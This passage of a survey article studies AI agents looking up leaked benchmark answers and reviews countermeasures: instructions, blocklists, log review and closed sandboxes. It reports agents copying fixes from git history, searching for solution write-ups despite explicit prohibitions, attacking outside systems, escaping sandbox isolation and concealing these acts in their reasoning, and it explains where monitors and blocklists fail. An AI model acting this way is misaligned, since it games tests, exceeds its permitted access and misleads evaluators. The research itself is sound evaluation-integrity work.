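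| Agent | Leaked share | Leaked questions, unblocked | Leaked questions, blocked | Other questions | Gain by splitting | Gain by blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 6.6 points | 25.9 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 63.6% | 17.4 points | 4.8 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 59.8% | 31.8 points | 45.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 22.6 points | 26.9 points |
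| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 69.4% | 17.5 points | 11.5 points |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the effect estimated by splitting is only a quarter of that estimated by blocking, but for Apodex-mini it is more than three times as large. With the leaks blocked, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far worse on the leaked questions than on the others, while Apodex-mini did better on them. The assumption that the two groups of questions are equally difficult can therefore fail in either direction, and a tester can't tell which from the split alone.

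Some of these percentages come from small groups, with 27 leaked questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 42 for Apodex-mini. Apodex-mini got two fewer questions right after blocking, which could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The drop for Agents-A1 is much clearer, from 130 correct answers to 66 on the same 142 questions.

The block lowered Agents-A1's overall score from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four agents lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points, and the ranking of the five did not change. But Pang and colleagues had an interest in finding leaks, because their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, scores 61.6%, which is below Agents-A1's score before the block and above it afterwards. They say they have released their code, data and model weights, which would let others check the result.

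It is also risky to treat every leak as a copied answer. In one of their logged runs, an agent recognised that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a dataset entry with the answer. It had already found the same answer in independent sources, so the leak may have changed nothing. Blocking accounts for such cases, because an agent that didn't need the leak will still answer correctly without it.

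Blocking sources does not remove answers that a model has memorized. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without retrieval, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. They attribute this to the increasing breadth of models' knowledge. A strong model could therefore use search only to confirm a tentative answer from memory.

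Discarding the leaked questions causes the same problem as splitting them. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with a different kind of leak. Models had to find the file responsible for a software bug, and 63 of 199 bug reports in the benchmark named a correct file. The researchers had paired each report with a similar one from outside the benchmark, and they discarded a pair if either report named a correct file. The benchmark reports they kept were about half as long as those they discarded (172 words against 328) and came from a different mix of projects. The results therefore describe how models do on shorter reports and may not apply to bug reports in general.

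Splitting is still easier to do, because it needs only the logs of a finished run. Researchers can use those logs to count how often an agent comes across answers, but not to measure how much the answers helped. Blocking requires a second run and control over the search tool. Han and colleagues used Perplexity's agents for most of their work partly because the company lets customers exclude websites. The other companies' agents did not offer enough search settings for the same experiments.

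### Leakage and the age of a test

Wang and colleagues report that older benchmarks leak more, probably because websites have had longer to copy, index and discuss them. Their figures support this only loosely. MedMCQA and the medical questions from MMLU have the highest leak rates, but MedQA, the oldest of the six sets, has a rate of 2.7%, slightly lower than that of Medbullets, which dates from 2025.

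One reason may be that the agent searched less on MedQA. It averaged 6.6 steps per question on MedQA and 15.9 on MedMCQA, so it had more than twice as many chances to find an answer on MedMCQA. The agent found an explicit answer in 0.5% of its steps on MedQA, 1.7% on MMLU and 2.3% on MedMCQA, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% on the three sets from 2025. By this measure, every older set leaks more than every newer one, although the difference between MedQA and Medbullets is too small to mean much.

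The age of a set is also hard to define. Medbullets became a benchmark in 2025, but its questions come from Twitter posts between April 2022 and December 2023. The six sets also differ in source, difficulty and popularity. None of these studies ran the same agent on the same test every few months, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of age.

Besides copies of the dataset, the agents that Pang and colleagues studied on BrowseComp found logs from earlier evaluations, recordings of other agents solving the same question, and research papers that printed a question and its answer as a case study. One agent read a GitHub discussion about whether the official answer to its question was misspelled. These other pages exist because people used the benchmark, so a popular benchmark will keep accumulating them.

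Research on leakage can add to it by publishing benchmark answers. Pang and colleagues print several BrowseComp answers in their appendix, where search agents can find them. Han and colleagues redacted the answers in their examples and require users to sign in and accept conditions before downloading the logs of their runs.

Copies of a test can appear online soon after its release. HLE came out in January 2025, and by mid-June Perplexity's agents were retrieving copies of it for more than 3% of its questions. Han and colleagues have since asked for several of these copies to be removed or gated, so anyone who repeats their experiment will find a different set of pages.

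## Case reports from programming contests, code repositories and agent tests

Agents found answers on Hugging Face because people had copied a test there. For programming contests and open-source software, the answers are public even if nobody copies a test. Contest organisers publish their solutions after a round, and open-source projects keep their bug fixes public.

Most of the evidence about lookups in these settings comes from developers who noticed something odd in a test run and evaluators who reviewed old logs. Their reports show that lookups happen and how people caught them, but they are much weaker evidence of how often lookups happen, because each report covers a few models on a few tests and developers who notice nothing don't write reports.

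### How soon contest solutions appear

Other contestants' programs can be available before any editorial. Some Codeforces rounds end with a period of "open hacking", in which users look for inputs that break each other's accepted programs. When announcing an educational round for 23 June 2025, awoo (2025) told contestants that they could copy and test any solution for 12 hours after the two-hour contest.

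The wait for an editorial depends on the site and the type of round. nkamzabek (2019), in *Late editorials*, asked why most editorials for recent educational rounds had taken one or two days. Commenters in another Codeforces thread, *Why can't editorials be already prepared before the round even started?*, write that editorials for the two easiest divisions usually go up within minutes of submissions closing, and that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, usually publishes editorials instantly. All of these times are users' impressions rather than measurements.

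Differences in how soon sites publish editorials could distort a comparison between them. Suppose a tester runs an agent with open search three hours after every contest. The agent may find the editorial for an AtCoder problem but not for a problem from an educational round on Codeforces, and would then do better on AtCoder even if the problems were equally hard.

### Contest benchmarks that switch search off

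Zheng and colleagues object that the original LiveCodeBench used recent problems but did not stop a model with tools from finding solutions or hints online during the test. They designed LiveCodeBench Pro with this in mind and ran the models on its 584 problems without search or a terminal.

Testing models without tools has a drawback, because people often use them with tools and the results can differ greatly. OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts per problem. Zheng and colleagues measured 2116 for the model's high-effort setting with no tools and one attempt. Ten attempts raised the medium-effort setting's rating from 1793 to 2334, still about 400 points below OpenAI's figure.

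Zheng and colleagues suspect that tools explain most of the remaining gap. With tools, a model can compile its program and try the sample inputs, compare its answers with those of a slow but reliable program, and look for patterns in small cases. These uses are all legitimate and don't need the web. But Zheng and colleagues also list search engines among the tools behind such high ratings, and they don't measure how much each tool contributes, even though an agent that read a few contest editorials would produce the same kind of gap.

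Zheng and colleagues tested the models with search off, so they can at least rule out lookups as an explanation for changes in the scores. The ratings of three leading models fell sharply on the most recent contests, with o4-mini-high dropping from above 2300 to around 1900. In an open-web test, the drop could have meant that the newest editorials were harder to find. One explanation they offer is that organisers have started choosing problems that language models are bad at, to discourage contestants from cheating.

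MathArena also tests models without search. For Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that usually require programming, Balunovic and colleagues let models run Python and C++ code up to 20 times per problem, but they describe no search tool. In the rest of MathArena, the models answer without tools.

Search access matters most for models that join the leaderboard late, which Balunovic and colleagues mark as released after the competition. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has the best average on four competitions held between February and May of that year. The competition solutions had probably been online for months by the time GPT-5 was tested, so its scores would have meant very little if it had had open search.

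Neither project gives models a search tool, so neither measures how often models look up editorials. The rates for copies of HLE or MedQA are no substitute, because a contest problem has a distinctive title and an editorial that is easy to find. A tester could measure the effect directly by running the same agent on the same problems during the contest and again the next day.

### Fixes left in a repository's history

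A repository stores a project's code. Most projects manage theirs with git, a program that records every change as a *commit* so that programmers can return to an earlier version. To build a test from an old bug, a benchmark maker copies the repository and restores the code to its state just before the fix. The agent must then repair the bug, and the project's own tests check the result.

The answer date is the day the project published the fix, which can be years before anyone runs the test. By then the fix may be available in later commits, newer releases, and public discussions of the bug.

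The later commits can leak even without internet access. Restoring an old version of the code does not delete them, so the history may still contain everything up to the day the benchmark maker copied the repository. An agent can read that history with ordinary programming tools, so that day becomes *R*.

Users of SWE-bench Verified reported this problem in 2025. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, the SWE-bench team has since removed the later history from its test environments and cleaned them further in early 2026. But people who had already downloaded the environments, including Cursor, still had the old versions.

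*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports the same flaw in two related benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. The developers of a third, SWE-PolyBench, had fixed their published environments but not the code that builds them, so any newly built copy would have the flaw again.

Tests that a company builds from its own code can leak too. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a test made from code changes that programmers at the software company Superconductor had already completed. Agents recovered the solutions from the repository's history and from the company's records of those changes.

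### Poolside's weekend jump

Poolside, the AI company where Adams and colleagues work, was training a model called Laguna M.1 by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. One Monday in 2026, the team found that a training run's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type, had risen by 20% over the weekend to about 64%. They do not say whether the 20% means percentage points, so the earlier score could have been about 44% or about 53%.

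A score of 64% would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, which made the team suspect a shortcut. They found that the test environments still contained the later history and that the model was taking the fixes from it.

After the team removed the history, agents looked for the fixes in the projects' public repositories on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they turned to web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. In both examples the article prints from this stage, the agent's command ended with an error.

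Adams and colleagues do not report what the run scored after they removed the history, or how many of its solutions it had copied. Without those figures, the jump is a poor estimate of how much the leak raised the score, because a weekend of training may also have made the model better at programming. The jump is still good evidence that a leak can raise a score enough to put the wrong model first.

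Published cases probably over-represent large, sudden leaks because these are easier to notice. Poolside noticed the problem through a sudden jump in scores. A model that had copied fixes since its first evaluation would not have shown such a jump, and a leak worth two points could pass for ordinary progress.

The team also found lookups that were harder to classify. In a graphics task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent found a small public program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues point out that recognising a related problem and adapting its solution is a key part of software engineering. Any count of leaks depends on how the reviewer classifies such cases.

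### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Jain had a language model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the solution passed. In 57% of the runs, it judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% of runs, by its judgment, the agent took the fix from the repository's history.

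Sixty-three percent of the successful runs involved retrieving the fix. Opus scored 87.1%, so if that score comes from the same runs, Opus retrieved the fix in about 400 of its 637 successes. But when Cursor removed the history and most internet access, the score fell by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks, so Opus could apparently have fixed roughly three quarters of those 400 bugs without looking up the answer.

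Jain does not report any human check of the auditor's judgments. Even small changes to a test can affect how often agents look for the fix. Instructing agents to work without stopping increased the number of attempts. In one case, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the test machine had a newer version of the program in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

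### NIST's review of old logs

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past tests. Hamin and Edelman separate two problems in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In *grader gaming*, an agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. In *solution contamination*, it solves a task with information that the tester did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the setting the test imitates. Solution contamination is broader than search-time contamination because it includes answers left on the test machine.

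CAISI had too many logs to read by hand, so it used language models to score them, as *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. The models used a list of known shortcuts for each benchmark, with examples of what did and didn't count and a category for anything else. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reports. Nobody checked the runs that the models had passed as clean, so the published rates are lower bounds.

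One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from human hacking competitions. The agent must break into a system or examine files to find a hidden string called a flag. Contestants often publish explanations of their solutions afterwards. The review found four runs, or 0.3% of the logs, that succeeded with the help of such pages, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In other runs, agents found a flag accidentally left in one of the task's configuration files.

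CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed. In two tasks, o3 used this access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, and then solved the task. Hamin and Edelman report a rate of 0.1% across five models that each attempted 498 tasks. The rate for o3 alone was 0.4%, and the review found no such case for the other four models.

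The review also looked for agents reading later commits in the repository's history. It found that Claude Opus 4 had opened some, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. A search for suspicious actions alone would have counted these runs as leaks.

In about 55% of all runs in Cursor's audit, the model succeeded with a fix it had retrieved, while Hamin and Edelman report 0.1% for a similar test. The tests used different tasks and instructions, and Cursor's figure relies on an auditor with no reported human check. Claude Opus 4.8, which Cursor tested, is also much newer than any model in the CAISI review. Jain found the problem far more often in newer models than in older ones, though the difference was smaller for OpenAI's models. A low rate in older models is therefore weak evidence that newer models will have a low rate too.

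### The UK institute's cyber tests

CAISI found that agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, for example, some models tried to guess the flag in most of their attempts at the tasks, but none guessed correctly. Counting attempts to cheat therefore gives much higher rates than counting successes.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of agents' attempts to cheat. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The institute's researchers used a language model to search for such shortcuts in cyber tests where the agent had to find a flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating for all five models.

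| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures combine web searches for solutions with very different conduct, such as attacking computers outside the task or probing the evaluation software for the answer. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the web, while the Claude models more often bypassed the test environment's restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions the most, so the other models' rates of detected web lookup must be lower than Sol's, which can be no higher than 12.6%.

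The 14.1% for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, which suggests that the details of a model's training matter more.

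These attempts should not have inflated the institute's published scores, because staff read the logs by hand before publishing and, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the results. The study therefore shows how often agents try something prohibited when their answers are carefully reviewed, but not how much scores would rise with a less careful tester.

Testers need a record of what the agent did, because asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to detect a lookup. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often unreliable too. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions in question, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of them in 40% of cases.

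Mistakes in a test can also provoke this behaviour. The institute accidentally gave one model an impossible task. The model kept looking for a way around it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into the evaluation system, which held the answer. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

### Anthropic's corrected BrowseComp scores

In March 2026, Anthropic made small corrections to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find hard-to-find facts on the web. An improved detection program had found answers that the models reached in unintended ways. The corrections appear in the models' system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes on each model's tests.

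| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Newly flagged answers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Run again without the leaks; 8 still correct |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Run again without the leaks; 5 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked wrong |

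The scores depended more on how the flagged answers were treated than on how many there were. Each question is worth about 0.08 points, so marking all 11 of Opus's flagged answers wrong would have lowered its multi-agent score by about 0.87 points. Rerunning those questions lowered it by only 0.24, because Opus found most of the answers without the leaked pages. The single-agent corrections are probably too harsh, because they assume the model would have got every flagged question wrong.

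Even the second runs may slightly overstate how much the leaks helped. An agent that gets 87% of questions right will sometimes answer a question correctly on the first attempt and miss it on the second, whether or not it had help. Chance could plausibly explain one of the three answers that Opus lost. Sonnet lost six of its 11, which is harder to attribute to chance, although its corrected score fell by the equivalent of seven questions.

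The 11 flagged answers are less than 1% of the test, whereas Pang and colleagues flagged between 2% and 11% of questions for the agents they ran on what appears to be the same benchmark. Anthropic already had a list of blocked sources, which it extended before the second runs, so its figure covers only the leaks that got past the earlier list. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's agents were less prone to use leaked answers.

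## Trials of countermeasures: instructions, blocked sites and closed networks

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after the runs finished. Testers can also try to prevent lookups beforehand. The simplest way is to tell the agent not to do them, and the most drastic is to cut it off from the internet. Stronger measures stop more lookups, but they also stop more of the ordinary research that a person doing the same task would be allowed to do.

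### Telling agents not to look

An instruction in the system prompt is easy to add and leaves the search tool available for legitimate use, but it works only if the model follows it.

The security company Dreadnode tested such instructions in July 2026 (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). It ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking-contest problems that CAISI also used. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The first prompt did not mention cheating. The second told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search the internet for the solution. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct answer.

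The tasks come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and write-ups of their solutions are public. The agents had a search tool and could open web pages, so they were technically able to look up the solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if it named the contest or asked for a write-up, even if it returned nothing. They also counted attempts to find the answer on the test machine itself, but allowed searches for general techniques.

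They audited all 1,518 runs but excluded 23 from the results because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the second prompt. Some percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | No instruction | Mild instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs with a web lookup | 31.8% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Runs with a search of the test machine | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
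| Tasks passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The strict instruction cut web lookups by more than four fifths, but the number of runs in which models searched the test machine rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some of the cheating, since seven models searched the machine only after the strict warning. The increase could also be due to chance.

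Models responded very differently to instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 tasks without an instruction and on none with the strict one. For Grok 4.20, the number fell only from 12 to 10. In a run under the strict instruction, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and noted that it should not read the document. After about 80 more messages without success, it opened the write-up and used the solution.

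In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the paper's figures are less alarming. No model attempted to cheat on more tasks under the strict instruction than with no instruction. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 16 tasks under the mild instruction, compared with 7 under none, but its sessions were unusually long, and with so many comparisons, one large increase could be due to chance. Three models, including Flash, had one or two more cheated passes with an instruction than without, but the paper estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks.

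The baseline rate of 37.1% is a share of passes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.3% that CAISI found on Cybench. Passes that involved cheating make up 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. However, CAISI counted only runs in which the lookup produced the solution, and it tested older models. An agent is also likely to search more when it is given a search tool and no rule against using it.

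An instruction does not stop a model from recalling answers it has memorised. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's public training data runs to May 2025, after all of these contests, so some of the passes without cheating may have come from memory.

Vague or excessive rules can distort a test too. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes such a case in CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw. The old prompt restricted agents to the material provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. Agents that obeyed were at a disadvantage against those that ignored the rule, so the score partly measured obedience. The new prompt allows the source code but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. For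 Cybench, CAISI had never told agents that they could not look up solutions.

### Blocking known sites

The next step is to block particular sites. The tester keeps a list of addresses, and the program that runs the tools removes search results from those addresses and blocks attempts to open the pages. It has to do both because a search snippet alone can contain the answer.

Blocking works for the sites on the list. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell. But it is hard to know which sites to list. Wang and colleagues note that a check for dataset hosts misses forums, question banks and educational sites. In one of their examples, Tongyi Deep Research was working towards its own answer when it found the question on Chegg, a homework-help site, and switched to the answer there. Wang and colleagues attribute the leaks in newer test sets partly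 to research papers about language models, which a tester can hardly block without also blocking much of the scientific literature.

In the three lookups from the Dreadnode runs that Kouremetis and colleagues describe in detail, the agents found write-ups in different places. One lookup led to a personal blog, another to the contest organisers' code repository, and the third to both a personal website and CTFtime, a site that collects contest write-ups. Blocking CTFtime might not have stopped any of these lookups, because the agent that tried it also had the personal website.

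Blocklists also tend to grow only after something has got past them. Anthropic used a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam and published it in an appendix to the Opus 4.6 system card. An improved detection program later found three more cases of cheating on that test, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Adding sites after the fact, as Anthropic also did for BrowseComp, does not block copies that nobody has found yet.

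Longer blocklists also exclude more legitimate material. A tester who blocks all of GitHub cuts off many benchmark copies, but also software manuals and example code. Blocking the package registries that Poolside's agents tried next would have interfered with installing ordinary software.

### Reading the logs

Some lookups will get past any list of blocked sites, so testers also review the record of each run, usually using a language model for the first pass. This lets the tester decide what to do about a lookup, though it does not prevent one.

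CAISI's system sends each record to three reviewing models. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated on a scale from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a detection if the average is at least 5. The reviewers also receive the intended solution, because without it they often misclassified legitimate but unusual ways of finding a flag as shortcuts. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that report too much, such as every internet search, then refining the rules by hand, because a person can discard a false alarm but will never see a case that the model missed.

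Long runs are harder to review. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer and found that it missed signs of cheating in records of more than 100 messages. The average record in their study had about 111. They therefore added a program that searched for telltale patterns, such as contest names in search queries. The model looked again wherever it and the program disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

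They do not report how accurate the whole procedure is. The reviewer, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The pattern search makes it unlikely that this rate was low because the reviewer was lenient towards its own runs, but a different reviewer would have removed the doubt.

Review also requires a complete record, which commercial research agents often don't provide. If logs are published, other people can check them later for problems nobody knew about at the time. After users discovered the later commits in SWE-bench Verified, they could check the logs of leaderboard entries to see which entries had used those commits.

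### Failing, discarding or rerunning

Once a tester finds that an agent looked up an answer, the score depends on how the tester treats that run. CAISI suggests discarding such runs by hand if they are rare, and having a reviewing model mark them as failures if they are common. Marking a run as a failure gives the agent no credit for breaking the rules, but it assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding the run avoids that assumption but changes which tasks the score covers.

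Dreadnode's data show how much this matters. The table applies each rule to the 506 runs without an instruction.

| Treatment of runs with attempted cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept a correct answer | 41.5% |
| Discard the run | 38.9% |
| Mark the run as failed | 26.1% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating. They say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, since only two of its ten passes were clean. But both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently solve many of the tasks on which they had cheated. Under the mild instruction, nine of GPT-5.4's 11 passes were clean. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes out of 19 without an instruction and 20 out of 20 with the mild one.

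The runs under the strict instruction give a better estimate of the score without lookups. It is 34.4% if every remaining cheated pass counts as a failure and 36.6% if every one counts as a success. Lookups therefore inflated the 41.5% score by about 5 to 7 points, not 15. Chance could shift that estimate by around four points either way, and the strict wording may have affected more than lookups.

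Nearly all of the difference comes from five tasks. Without an instruction, agents passed these tasks 40 times, always with cheating. Under the strict instruction, they passed them 15 times, nine of those without cheating. Agents passed the other 18 tasks 170 times in each condition. Looking up the solution seems to have mattered mainly where the problem was too hard for most of the models. Agents also tried to cheat most often on the five tasks, in 64% to 86% of runs on each. Discarding runs with attempted cheating therefore removes many attempts at the hardest tasks, which helps explain why the discard rule gives a score as high as 38.9%.

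The choice of how to count runs with cheating can make a result useless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to R&D World, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained on several long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The case concerns cheating in general, but frequent lookups would cause the same problem.

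Rerunning the task with the source blocked is the fairest treatment because it gives the agent a chance to succeed honestly, as Opus 4.6 did on most of its rerun BrowseComp questions. But it takes more time and money, and the agent may find another copy of the source. If a third of all runs need repeating, as in the Dreadnode baseline, it makes more sense to change the test.

### Closing the network

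A tester can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer whose network rules the tester controls. The strictest version has no outside connection. A looser one allows connections only to addresses the tester has approved. This keeps the agent from reaching a new copy of the answer on an unknown site, which a blocklist would miss until someone found it.

CAISI set different rules for different tests after reviewing what its agents did online. Its coding tests now run fully offline, while its cyber tests allow agents to install software packages and visit approved sites. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its logs. On cyber tasks, agents also read manuals and consulted FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that is useful for breaking some codes.

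An approved site can still reveal the answer, as the PubMed abstracts may have done for Valyu Deep Research. Package registries have the same weakness in coding tests. In CAISI's tests, one way o3 obtained the newer code was by installing it with a package manager.

A tester can avoid this by downloading the necessary packages and manuals beforehand and placing them inside the sandbox. For a bug-fixing test, the copies must predate the fix. Forecasting tests can use a similar method, a *frozen corpus*, which is a fixed collection of saved pages. In both cases, the agent can use only what someone thought to save. Wang and colleagues recommend a shared frozen corpus for research agents, so that differences in scores come from the models and not from what each company's search engine returns.

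Closing the network does not remove answers already on the test machine, such as the later commits at Poolside. It also works only if the isolation holds. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached a real outside host despite OpenAI's intended isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal answer keys. Testers who close the network therefore still have reason to read the logs.

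### Search that bypasses the sandbox

An agent's search tool may also keep working after the sandbox is sealed. The agent's commands run on the tester's computer, but the model usually runs on its developer's servers, and some developers run web search there too. When such a model requests a search, the developer's system carries it out, adds the results to the model's context and sends only the reply to the tester's computer. The search never passes through the sandbox's network, so no rule there can block it.

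The tester has to switch this tool off separately, in the settings sent with each request to the model. If the test allows some searching, the tester can restrict it only as far as the developer's settings permit. Han and colleagues encountered this limit with several companies' agents.

The Dreadnode set-up also had two routes to the web: search tools and the sandbox's own connection. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a web server. It then found a write-up with the search tool and downloaded the page through the sandbox. Cutting the sandbox's connection would have stopped the download, but one of the search snippets already mentioned the trick of putting an extra slash in the address.

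### What a closed test leaves out

*CTFusion* (2026) describes searching the web for similar flaws and known techniques as a normal first step for people solving problems in hacking contests. An agent without search has to recall these from training, so its score can understate how well it would do in ordinary use. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be necessary, or may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability.

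Scores from open and closed tests are also hard to compare, and readers often cannot tell which kind they are looking at. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from other evaluators' published logs that they ran it without. It had to learn this from the logs because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred set-up. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers specify what access agents should have.

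Evaluators could still allow normal searching if they used problems whose solutions nobody has published yet. An agent could then look up techniques and manuals, as a human contestant does, without finding a write-up. Kouremetis and colleagues cite *CTFusion* as arguing that only live, unreleased challenges are a lasting remedy. As with the programming contest at the start, each problem works only until somebody posts a solution.

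## What a fresh-question score measures when search is allowed

Even if nobody has posted a solution, search changes what a test measures. A closed-book score depends on what the model learned in training and what it can work out. With search, the score also depends on the queries the model writes, the pages the search service returns, and how well the model reads them. Whether this matters depends on the kind of question.

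The table compares three kinds of question under three kinds of access. For contest problems and events, "fixed evidence" means pages or search results saved before the answer was public. For recent facts, the saved pages contain the answer on purpose.

| Question | Closed-book | Open web | Fixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem with a published solution | Solving it with techniques learned in training | An unknown mix of solving it and finding the solution | Solving it with the help of reference material |
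| Recent fact | Guessing, plus anything the model already knew | Finding and reading the right page | Finding and reading the right page among the same pages for every model |
| Undecided event | Forecasting from background knowledge | Forecasting, plus finding current news and other people's forecasts | Forecasting from the same news as every other model |

A contest problem attempted with open web access is the only combination of question type and access whose score has no clear meaning. For a question about a recent fact, looking up the answer is the whole task, and the score without search is mainly useful for checking that the question is fresh.

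### Questions meant for lookup

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) designed *RealTime QA* for systems that look up answers. Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and systems had a week to answer. Over a year and 1,470 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44.9% right without documents and 66.5% with articles from a Google search of the three sites. It got 43.9% with Wikipedia passages from December 2018, so documents helped only if they were recent.

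The closed-book score is well above zero because a model can guess among the options and about a tenth of the questions test older facts. For example, when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one question was what year the browser first appeared.

In the project's first weeks, GPT-3's accuracy held steady or improved when it searched within about 24 hours of the questions' release, then dropped substantially when it searched later. For a contest problem, the same delay would usually raise the score. Kasai and colleagues publish the time of every submission, and they consider a later comparison fair only if the system uses nothing newer than the original week.

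In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) use 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Others have answers that change within a year, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game award. Adding Google results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points when only the main answer had to be right, and by 49.0 points when every statement in the response did.

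The answer key to questions like these can go out of date. If the board-game award has a new winner, an agent that finds the new name loses the point, and a model that repeats the old name gets it. Vu and colleagues therefore update the answers regularly and ask testers to use the latest version soon after its release. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a program that visits a website and works out the correct answer at the moment of the test, so the key stays current as long as the program can read the website.

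### The same pages for every agent

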